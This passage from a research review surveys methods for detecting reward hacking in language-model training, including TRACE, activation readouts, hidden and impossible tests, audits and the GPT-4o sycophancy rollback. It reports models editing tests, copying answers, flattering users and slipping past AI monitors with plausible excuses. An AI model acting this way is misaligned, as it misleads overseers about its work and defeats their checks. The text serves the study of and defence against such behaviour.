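Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for exploitation inside the reward model. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers before calculating a score, and the set of all possible lists is its *latent space*. Their reward model, InfoRM, is trained to compress this list, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding as much of the rest as possible.

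The researchers first record where responses from the model before reinforcement learning fall in this space. They then measure how far each new response lies from them:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu).$$

Here s is the new response's position, μ is the average position of the old responses, and Σ describes how the old responses vary. This *Mahalanobis distance* gives more weight to deviations in directions where the old responses varied little. For example, suppose the space has two independent features, and the old responses have a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A response that differs from the average by 2 on the first feature alone has a distance of 2, which is unremarkable, while one that differs by 1 on the second alone has a distance of 10.

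If the old responses follow a normal distribution, a standard test gives the probability of seeing a distance at least as large as each one by chance. The researchers flag a response when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and use the share of flagged responses to measure how severe the reward hacking is.

They tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers, while the trained models' other responses stayed close to those from before training. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also preferred the trained model's responses less often in the later stages.

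Information about quality enters this method in several places. InfoRM learns from human comparisons, so its latent space reflects what people preferred. The distance measure also assumes that the old responses are a good standard and that unusual departures from them are bad. This assumption could fail, since a correct method that the old model never used may appear as an outlier, while an error that the old model often made, like the accepted errors in the opening example, may not appear as one.

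The evidence for the method also rests on GPT-4's labels, because Miao and colleagues had no gold score. They gave GPT-4 a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. The results are good evidence that the method finds these symptoms, but they do not establish that it finds a fluent, relevant answer that contains a false claim, which GPT-4 might also have missed. The pattern also seems to depend on InfoRM, since the researchers did not see it in the latent space of an ordinary reward model.

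Like any average of scores for single responses, the share of outliers cannot reveal collapse either.

### How early the answer appears

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that exploiting a flaw is usually easier than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, estimates how much of its written reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and calculate the average proxy reward at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these averages.

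For example, suppose the model earns an average reward of 0.2 with no reasoning, 0.9 with a quarter of it, and 1 from the halfway point onwards. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.875. A model that needs its reasoning might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of it, for an area of 0.325. Wang and colleagues treat a response as hacking if its score is above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

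They tested this on models they had trained to exploit planted flaws. In maths, either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the checker accepted negative numbers. In coding, either the prompt contained a solution, or the checker accepted any program containing the keyword "else". Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks the method flags, with a maximum of 1.

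The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B in a test that mixed responses to prompts with and without a leaked answer.

| Task | TRACE (F1) | Another model reading the reasoning (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Coding | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |

TRACE also did well when only part of the training data contained a flaw. Its F1 quickly rose above 0.8 once the model began to hack, whether about a quarter of the maths problems had leaked answers or half of them had a faulty checker. It caught the minus-sign trick because the model already gave negative answers when the researchers interrupted its reasoning early.

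The impossibility results still apply to the TRACE score. A developer can calculate it from the prompts, the policy and the flawed checker, so the score would not change if the labels of correct answers and accepted errors were reversed. Using it to identify hacks requires assuming that they take less effort than honest solutions and that the starting model does not hack. These assumptions held in the experiments because the researchers had planted easy shortcuts. They also knew the shortcuts, so they could label the test responses by replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one or by rerunning the checker without its flaw.

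TRACE's assumptions can fail in other settings. A model that can solve a problem without reasoning will earn the reward early without hacking. The score also rises if a model keeps writing after it has found the answer, as reasoning models often do on easy problems. If the starting model already exploits some flaws, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss hacks. One small coding model stopped writing any reasoning when it hacked, so there was no reasoning to cut.

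A hack can also require effort. When Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model took longer to learn to exploit it but eventually earned almost the same reward. The monitoring model was more useful here because the calculation appeared in the written reasoning. The researchers expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hack in ways that keep the score low, but they did not test this.

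A model that copies a leaked answer gives the right number. This is an accepted error if the task was to work out the answer, but not if the task was only to state it, and measuring effort cannot determine which task was intended.

TRACE may be most useful for deciding where to look. In one case study, Wang and colleagues split responses into two groups by TRACE score and used a language model to compare the groups. The comparison showed that the problem numbers revealed the answers. The scores narrowed the search, but reaching that conclusion required a reader who could recognise a leaked answer as a flaw in the task.

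### Reading the model's activations

A language model's internal activations might contain information about correctness that its outputs do not. The model has learned from a great deal of human text before RLVR begins, so it may represent a false statement differently from a true one even when it is about to write the false one. This is consistent with the impossibility results. The activations are identical in the two worlds of the proof, so a developer needs some reason, such as labelled examples, to believe that a particular pattern means "wrong".

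In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built such a readout from 100 pairs of responses in an existing dataset, School of Reward Hacks. Each pair contains one response that games a stated measure of quality and one that does the task properly. In one pair, the task was to explain photosynthesis clearly. The hacked response was a technical explanation followed by a claim that it deserved a high score for clarity.

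The researchers fed these responses to three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the end of each response. They averaged the difference in activations between the hacked and proper responses across 70 of the pairs, then found the words most closely associated with that difference, including "joke", "supposedly" and "bizarre". They built a new direction from the top 15 words alone and scored other responses by how far their activations lay along it.

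On the 30 remaining pairs, a hacked response scored higher than a proper one 90% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also rebuilt the direction without any examples of one kind of cheating, then tested it on that kind. Across the dataset's 33 kinds, the hacked response scored higher 91% to 97% of the time. Response length alone achieved only about 60%, so the readout was not just detecting length.

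These are strong results for so few labels, but the readout detects something narrower than reward hacking. It worked best on cheats that read as absurd, such as strings of jargon or sentences addressed to the judge, and worst on plausible fabricated citations and excessive politeness, which look like ordinary text. Braun and colleagues conclude that the direction represents absurdity and pretence, not an intention to cheat. The researchers supplied the responses, so the models had not chosen to cheat.

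Gradients alone don't identify hacks either. Moya and colleagues describe a method called Grift, which groups responses by the gradients they produce. Someone then has to inspect examples from each group to decide which groups to label as hacks, but the grouping reduces the number of responses to inspect.

This limits how far a developer can trust an activation readout on a new task. Labelled pairs from one kind of cheating may help detect another if the model represents the two similarly, as it did in most of this dataset. If optimisation favours errors that look normal, the readout will perform worst on the errors that training makes most common. Someone still has to look up a plausible citation to find out whether it is real.

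## What does an independent measure of quality add?

Looking up a citation provides evidence of whether a response is right, which the training record lacks. Developers can also get such evidence from expert reviewers, extra tests or a stronger AI judge. A check can serve as a *gold measure* if developers trust it more than the proxy and keep it out of the optimisation.

In the basic test, developers save the policy at several points in training (*checkpoints*) and sample responses to the same prompts from each checkpoint and from the reference model. They then track the proxy score, the gold score and the diversity of the responses.

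| Proxy | Gold measure | Diversity | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | largely kept | real improvement, as in run 1 |
| rises | flat or falls | largely kept | proxy overfitting, as in run 2 |
| rises | rises | falls sharply | output collapse onto good answers, as in run 3 |
| rises | flat or falls | falls sharply | both failures, as in run 4 |
| falls | falls | any | training has broken down in some other way |

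Whether a policy counts as improved depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the earlier best-of-n example, the gold score rose to 1.25 and then fell to 1.16. The final policy is better than the reference model but worse than the policy at the peak, so developers should report both comparisons.

Researchers should avoid choosing a checkpoint by its gold score and then reporting that same score as its quality. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gold score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.037 too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint's new responses to new prompts gives a fair estimate.

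### Classifying each step of training

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, uses two of the three measurements, the proxy score and an outside judge's score. Each step between consecutive checkpoints is labelled by whether each score rose or fell.

| Proxy | Outside judge | Label |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | stable alignment |
| rises | falls | reward hacking |
| falls | falls | optimization collapse |
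| falls | rises | proxy under-alignment |
| unchanged | unchanged | conservative stagnation |
| only one of the two changes | | mixed or ambiguous |

A separate flag, "evaluator gaming", marks steps in which a second judge moved in the opposite direction to the first.

The policies were about the size of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. Abahana trained them on conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, using DPO and several versions of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. By default, the judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, which each rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. For each of 30 pairs of checkpoints, Abahana compared the two responses to each of 64 prompts, giving 1,920 prompt-level transitions.

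Reward hacking was most common under aggressive PPO, which had no KL penalty. There, 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%, 95% confidence interval 10.2% to 18.8%) were labelled as reward hacking, compared with none of the 512 transitions from DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the rate under aggressive PPO to about 11%, but the confidence interval for the reduction included zero.

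In one example, a user asked about tax software. The earlier response named H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which do not appear to exist. The proxy score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, but the judges' ratings dropped from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Averages can hide failures like this. Suppose the judge's rating falls by 2 points on 8 of the 64 prompts and rises by half a point on the other 56. The average rises by 0.19, although an eighth of the responses became much worse. In 3 of Abahana's 12 training settings, the averages never showed reward hacking but some individual prompts did. In one of the three, the evidence is a single transition out of 128. The evidence is stronger in the other two, at 19 of 256 transitions and 12 of 128.

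The label "optimization collapse" means that both scores fell, regardless of how varied the outputs were. A policy that came to repeat one excellent answer, as in run 3, would count as stable alignment. Run 2 would not count as reward hacking because its correctness stayed flat. It would join the 724 transitions labelled mixed or ambiguous. Abahana recorded word-level diversity and repetition but did not use them in the classification. Adding a measure of variety would make the scheme much more useful for distinguishing proxy overfitting from output collapse.

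Noise is a more serious problem. Any change larger than 10⁻⁸ counts as a rise or fall, and each judge rated each response only once. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a judge is equally likely to give each a 6 or a 7. It will rate the second lower a quarter of the time. If the proxy rises in half of all transitions, 12.5% of transitions will look like reward hacking even though quality has not changed. The rate under aggressive PPO is not much higher.

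The counts for aggressive PPO are consistent with a good deal of noise. Both scores changed in 120 of the 256 transitions. These divided almost evenly into 26 stable, 37 hacking, 27 collapsing and 30 under-aligned. In the 63 of these where the proxy rose, the judge's rating fell 37 times and rose 26 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

Pooling all settings gives slightly stronger evidence. Among transitions where both scores changed, the judge's rating fell in 56% of those where the proxy score rose and 45% of those where the proxy score fell. But these transitions are not independent, because the same 64 prompts recur throughout.

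Abahana tested larger thresholds, and at 0.2 the number of hacking transitions dropped from 127 to 86. A larger threshold filters out small changes in the proxy but does little about a judge whose ratings vary by a whole point. A better method would be to rate each response several times and count only changes larger than the judge's usual variation.

Abahana also trained a simple statistical model to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each transition. It ranked a random hacking transition above a random non-hacking one 82% of the time. At the reported threshold, it caught 79% of the hacking transitions, but only one alarm in six was right. The training and test data shared prompts and training runs, so the result does not show that the model would work on new prompts or runs.

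Regression to the mean could explain part of this accuracy. The strongest predictor of hacking was a high previous rating from the judge, and a low previous proxy score also helped predict it. An unusually high rating tends to fall next time, and an unusually low proxy score tends to rise, even if the policy has not learned to exploit anything.

Comparing a trained model with its starting point avoids some of this noise, because the difference in quality is usually larger. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models that answered questions about images and had to refuse risky requests. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on one crude reward that strongly favoured refusals. Its proxy score rose, but a much larger judge model kept out of training rated its responses an average of 0.98 points lower on a 10-point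 scale than the starting model's. The researchers also counted short template refusals, a simple check for repetition that a quality score would miss.

One summary figure is not enough to describe a model's responses. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the judge classed only 18.3% of responses as reward hacking but rated 54.9% of all responses worse than the starting model's. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded agreement with reference answers, the average rating improved by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of responses were still rated worse.

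### Tests that the model has not seen

In programming, developers can keep some tests hidden and check whether a program that passes the visible ones also passes the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how well this detects reward hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the visible test files, so cheating was easy.

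The main comparison covered OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, running models from 2025. The researchers distinguished reward hacks, such as copying expected answers into the program, from heuristics that exploit patterns in the tests. A heuristic program might solve small inputs correctly and return 0 for all large ones.

Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacks and three as heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test. Failing a hidden test was therefore a good reason to inspect a program, but not proof of cheating.

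Passing the hidden tests did not prove a solution correct either. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed them all. Nine problems had faulty tests or rejected some valid answers, and on these, one reward hack from each agent also passed every test. Other hacks failed even the visible tests because the agent had copied only some of the answers, so checking only programs with perfect scores would miss them.

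Hidden tests can detect errors only on the kinds of input they cover. If a program would fail 5% of such tests, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten of them, and more tests would help. But if every test has a small input and the program fails only on large ones, a thousand more tests from the same collection will not reveal the error. Hidden tests are therefore good at finding memorised answers but often miss gaps that they share with the visible tests. The experiment with two preference models trained on halves of the same data had the same weakness.

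Gabor and colleagues had better results with AI judges that read the problem and the program. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors on the cases that people had reviewed, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. However, the data included only 12 examples of reward hacking, and people mainly reviewed programs that some detector had already flagged, so the researchers would probably have missed any hack that all the detectors missed. Contest programs are also short and have clear goals, which makes them easier to judge than changes to a large software project.

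### Two judges with the same bias

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the proxy. To see how much this matters, write the proxy score as true quality plus an error, $E_P$, and the gold score as true quality plus its own error, $E_G$. Suppose that everything follows a normal distribution and that quality is independent of both errors. Selecting responses for a high proxy score then raises the gold score by the proxy gain multiplied by

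$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Cov}(E_P, E_G)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(E_P)}.$$

If true quality and the errors in the proxy and gold scores each have a variance of 1, true quality rises by half as much as the proxy score. When the errors are independent, the gold score also rises by half as much, so it measures the improvement accurately. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gold score rises by 0.9 of the proxy gain and overstates the improvement, because nearly half of its rise comes from the correlated error.

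Averaging five judges that each have this correlation with the proxy would still give 0.9. Adding judges removes the errors peculiar to each one but not the error they share. Moya and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Helping or herding?*, which found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

Two judges from different companies may share a bias because their developers used similar training data or because the judges received the same instructions. In Abahana's study, both judges received the same short request for a helpfulness rating. Their agreement might reflect real quality or a shared bias towards fluent answers, and the study included no human ratings that could distinguish the two.

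Disagreement between the judges is informative, but it can also come from noise. Their average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 transitions between checkpoints (45%). Two scores moving at random would do so about half the time. Abahana calls this evaluator gaming, but many of the changes were tiny. With a threshold of 0.1 points, only one of the 14 cases remained.

Developers can measure how often judges make the same mistakes if they have a set of carefully checked responses. Suppose each of two judges approves 20% of the wrong responses in this set. If their mistakes are independent, both judges will approve about 4% of the wrong responses. If they approve the same ones, that figure will be 20%, and the second judge will catch none of the first judge's mistakes. The set should include responses from the optimised policy, since training may have made the shared mistakes more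 common.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how several reassuring measurements can miss the same problem. The version released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25 was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

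According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the pre-release tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the favourable test results and the expert testers' impressions, and it released the update because users seemed to like it.

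The A/B tests were not independent of the training signal. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, training will encourage agreement, and it will look like an improvement in the test results. The tests on fixed prompts were more independent of the reward, but they did not cover this behaviour well enough. Only the expert testers noticed that something was wrong.

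OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the rollback, says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post gives a controlled comparison that isolates the new reward, or any measure of diversity. The case is therefore evidence of a proxy rewarding the wrong behaviour, but we can't tell whether the model's replies also became less varied.

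After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early trial. OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, which the company had studied but not included in its release checks.

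OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% among paid users. The A/B tests are useful because they cover real conversations outside the fixed set of prompts. But a sycophancy score becomes a proxy too once developers train on it. If OpenAI used a similar grader for training and testing, both results could miss the same subtle forms of flattery.

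### How many audits are enough?

In Moya and colleagues' terms, an *audit* reveals whether one accepted response is correct. In the earlier example with six accepted responses, auditing one rules out half of the 64 possible sets of labels.

To estimate the hacked share, a developer can audit a random sample of accepted responses at each checkpoint. The number needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. For shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ with average $\bar q$, the standard formula for comparing two proportions is

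$$n = \frac{\left[\,1.96\sqrt{2\bar q(1-\bar q)} + 0.84\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)+q_2(1-q_2)}\,\right]^2}{(q_2-q_1)^2}.$$

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For hacked shares of 10% and 20%, $\bar q$ = 0.15 and n = (0.99 + 0.42)²/0.01, so distinguishing them takes about 199 audited responses per checkpoint. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes nearly 700. Distinguishing runs 1 and 2, which have hacked shares of one third and two thirds, takes only about 35 from each.

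These figures are for independent responses and a perfect auditor. If the developer takes four responses from each prompt, and their correctness has a correlation of 0.5 within a prompt, the developer will need about 500 audits instead of 199. If the responses are independent but the auditor misses 30% of accepted errors, the auditor will measure shares of 10% and 20% as 7% and 14%, and the developer will need about 300 audits. A larger sample does not help if training makes errors harder to recognise, because the auditor will then miss a growing fraction of them.

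PCMD measures diversity by comparing correct responses to the same prompt, so it needs at least two correct responses per prompt. The hacked share, however, is easiest to estimate from one response to each of many prompts. A developer who wants both measures can audit one response to most prompts and several responses to each prompt in a smaller random group.

The hacked share also needs to be read alongside the acceptance rate. If acceptance rises from 50% to 90% while the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 10% to 20%, users see more correct answers (72% of all responses, up from 45%) but also more wrong ones that passed the checker (18%, up from 5%).

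### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues use audits to change training as well as to monitor it. At each step, they estimate the direction in the policy's parameter space that raises acceptance fastest, g, and the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, h. Estimating h requires audits. The simplest correction adds a step against h to ordinary training.

This step can also make correct responses less likely, because they depend on the same parameters. The researchers' *projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of h that points along g:

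$$v = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

A small step against v barely changes the acceptance rate, so if the checker accepts every correct response, any probability that accepted errors lose must go to correct responses.

For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.4). Then v = (0, 0.4). The table shows the effect of each correction separately, per unit of step size, excluding the effect of ordinary training.

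| Correction | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, against h | −0.60 | −0.52 | −0.08 |
| Projected, against v | 0 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

The plain correction removes more errors than the projected one, but it also removes some correct responses. The projected correction replaces the errors it removes with correct responses, though it still has to be strong enough to overcome the pressure toward accepted errors from ordinary training.

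Auditing every accepted response would be expensive, so the developer can audit a random sample instead. If the sample is a quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times in the estimate of h. This estimate is right on average but noisier than one from a full audit.

The table shows how both corrections performed on the earlier digit-replacement task, where the checker looked at only the last two digits. Results are averages over test prompts after 20 rounds of training.

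| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Plain correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Plain correction, one quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, one quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

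Audits made a large difference, and auditing a quarter of accepted responses worked nearly as well as auditing all of them. At that rate, the projected correction used 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for full auditing.

The projection itself mattered less, though it helped early on. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness was 85.0% with the projected correction and 65.6% with the plain one. By the end, the plain correction was slightly ahead, but each final test used only 128 responses, so differences of a point or two mean little.

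This setting was favourable for audits because the task had one obvious flaw, a program could check every answer exactly, and any accepted response could be selected for an audit. Human auditors make mistakes, and if they consistently approve one kind of error, the correction will not counteract it. Each prompt also had only one correct final answer, so the experiment does not show how audit corrections affect the variety of correct answers.

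An audit that has influenced training is no longer an independent check on the result. The researchers tested the final policies on separate prompts with exact labels. A developer without exact labels would need to set aside some audits for evaluation, preferably by different auditors, because the same auditors might repeat the mistakes the policy had learned to exploit.

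## Can altered tests expose proxy overfitting?

An altered test can expose errors in a proxy score across many responses at once, whereas an audit examines one response at a time. Investigators make a change whose effect on true quality they already know, then see how the score changes. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an error. If the change leaves quality the same, any movement in the score must come from the error. If the change makes success impossible, any success still recorded in the score is an error. Investigators can often do this with only the model's outputs, because the new information comes from knowing what the change should do.

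In the opening example, the six accepted answers A to F left 64 possible sets of labels. If D, E and F fail a new test that every correct answer must pass, only the 8 sets in which all three are wrong remain. This rules out run 2, in which D, E and F were the correct answers, but it does not prove run 1, because A, B and C could still be wrong in a way that the new test does not cover.

### Renaming the objects in a problem

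Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, use *isomorphic perturbation testing* to detect the behaviour mentioned in the opening section, where models list the label of each example instead of inferring a rule. They give a model facts about some trains, tell it which trains go east and which go west, and ask for a rule that explains the difference. They then check the model's answer against both the original problem and a copy in which every train and car has a new name.

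| | Original problem | Renamed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has a red car, train1 a blue one | t1 has a red car, t2 a blue one |
| Directions | train0 goes east, train1 west | t1 goes east, t2 west |
| Answer: "A train with a red car goes east" | passes | passes |
| Answer: "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" | passes | fails |

The model answers only once, and the researchers change only the problem used to check the answer. The change replaces the names but keeps the colours, so a rule about colours still works, while a list of the original names fails. The researchers call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

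The researchers gave each model 1,000 problems in four tiers of difficulty. OpenAI has not published full details of how it trained its models, so the entries for those models are the researchers' assumptions.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | presumably | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumably | 32 |
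| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 13 |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | yes | 0 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | no | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other OpenAI chat models | presumably not | 0 |

On the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of problems but gave a shortcut for 184 of 250. Under the original check, its accuracy would have been about 77%, and about 96% of the answers counted as correct would have been shortcuts. Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions listed particular cars.

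Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR. Every shortcut did come from such a model, but two Olmo 3 models trained the same way produced none, and Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR training, produced a few. RLVR therefore makes shortcuts possible but not inevitable, and comparing model families can't isolate its effect. Their controlled training experiment provides better evidence of the cause.

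If an answer fails only after renaming, it depends on names that should not matter. This does not prove an intention to cheat, since a model that found most of a rule and added one named exception would fail too. An answer that passes after renaming does not depend on names, but it could still list individual examples instead of stating a general rule. For example, a model could identify each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours, lengths and loads. This description would still pass after renaming but would be useless for a new train. Testing on new trains would expose the problem, as would limiting the length of the rule.

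### Changing what the score should ignore

Most tasks have no names to swap, but many have other features that should not affect the score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compares how a score responds to changes in such features with how it responds to changes in content. An investigator might add headings to an answer without changing its content, and separately correct a factual error without changing the layout. If the headings raise the score by 1.5 points and the correction raises it by 0.5, the scorer gives too much weight to presentation.

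To find out whether a policy has exploited this flaw, the investigator has to edit the responses of both the optimised policy and the reference model. Suppose their average scores are 8 and 6, and removing headings from both sets of responses lowers the averages to 6.4 and 5.9. The policy's lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, so three quarters of its apparent improvement depended on headings.

The detection figures for reinforcement learning, 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, give little indication of how well stress tests work on language models. About one alarm in five was false, and the method missed about one exploit in five. These figures already appear in the first version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which did not include a stress test. For that version, Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156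 expert-labelled episodes from settings such as Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Two of the detectors compared the proxy reward directly with the true objective, which a developer of a language model usually cannot observe. They also chose the detection thresholds using the same labelled episodes. Precision would drop where exploits were rarer, because a larger share of the alarms would come from honest responses.

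A large change in score after an edit to presentation is good evidence of a flaw only if the edit left quality unchanged. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and cutting an answer may remove a necessary caveat, so someone has to check the edits. A small change in score shows only that the score is not very sensitive to the features the investigator varied. A fluent answer with an invented citation would keep its high score however the investigator changed the layout. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length can strengthen another bias, which is another reason to vary several features, both separately and together.

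### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

An honest model can still succeed in the tests described so far. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) prevent this by making a programming task's tests contradict its instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. Any program that passes this test must therefore violate the instructions.

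The researchers made two altered versions of each of 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The *one-off* version changes one expected result. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it, so no ordinary function could pass both. In the main experiments, the researchers told models not to change the tests and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Models could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times.

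GPT-5's cheating rate varied enormously with the setting:

| Tasks | Condition | Passes on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | looser instructions | 92% |
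| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | strict instructions | 1% |

A cheating rate therefore describes a model in one setting. Instructions do not always have such a large effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of the final submissions as reward hacking. A prompt stressing valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. One of the tasks resembles an impossible test because its data contain no signal for a classifier to learn. Judges found less hacking there (16.3%) than on any other task the paper singles out, so impossible tasks do not always lead to more cheating.

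Impossible tasks are useful because nobody has to judge whether a passing program is correct. Zhong and colleagues used them to test AI monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One monitor missed a case in which the model claimed that its wrong behaviour was needed for "backward compatibility", an explanation that a human reader might also have believed.

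But the certainty depends on how well the researchers altered the tests. They used a language model to make the changes, then discarded any altered SWE-bench tests that the original solution or an empty one could pass. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from SWE-bench because the changes had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. A broken file could make a task impossible for the wrong reason, or a model could make an ordinary repair that is then counted as cheating. Even a valid task can produce a doubtful case. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, almost no programs passed, and most of those that did seemed to have been written to handle a wide range of possible tests.

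If the contradiction is real, a program that passes is an accepted error. But a pass does not show how often the model's ordinary successes are false. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats successfully on 76% of the rest. It would pass about 95% of tasks, and about 16% of those passes would be hacks. This assumes that the model cheats on hard tasks as often as on impossible ones, which may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of difficult ones.

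A failed attempt is better evidence of honesty if the model also explains what is wrong with the test, because a model that merely fails may have tried to cheat without success. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which used these problems in experiments with 20,111 agents, counted an agent as honest if it solved the real problem and failed the faulty test, or stopped and reported the fault. Impossible tasks also miss errors that a model makes without noticing. A program that handles only small inputs might pass a weak test suite on an ordinary task, but it would fail the altered test just as a correct program would.

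### Repairing a loophole afterwards

Researchers can use an impossible task to show that a score is false, and *counterfactual repair* to look for the cause. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave agents a list of orders to check against delivery records. The visible score was the fraction of orders on the agent's list that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without the necessary evidence.

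Three scripted episodes with six required orders show why the score alone is not enough. Real progress is the fraction of required orders with a correct entry.

| What the agent did | Score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders, but made mistakes in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Completed three and marked all six as complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Completed three and removed the others from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

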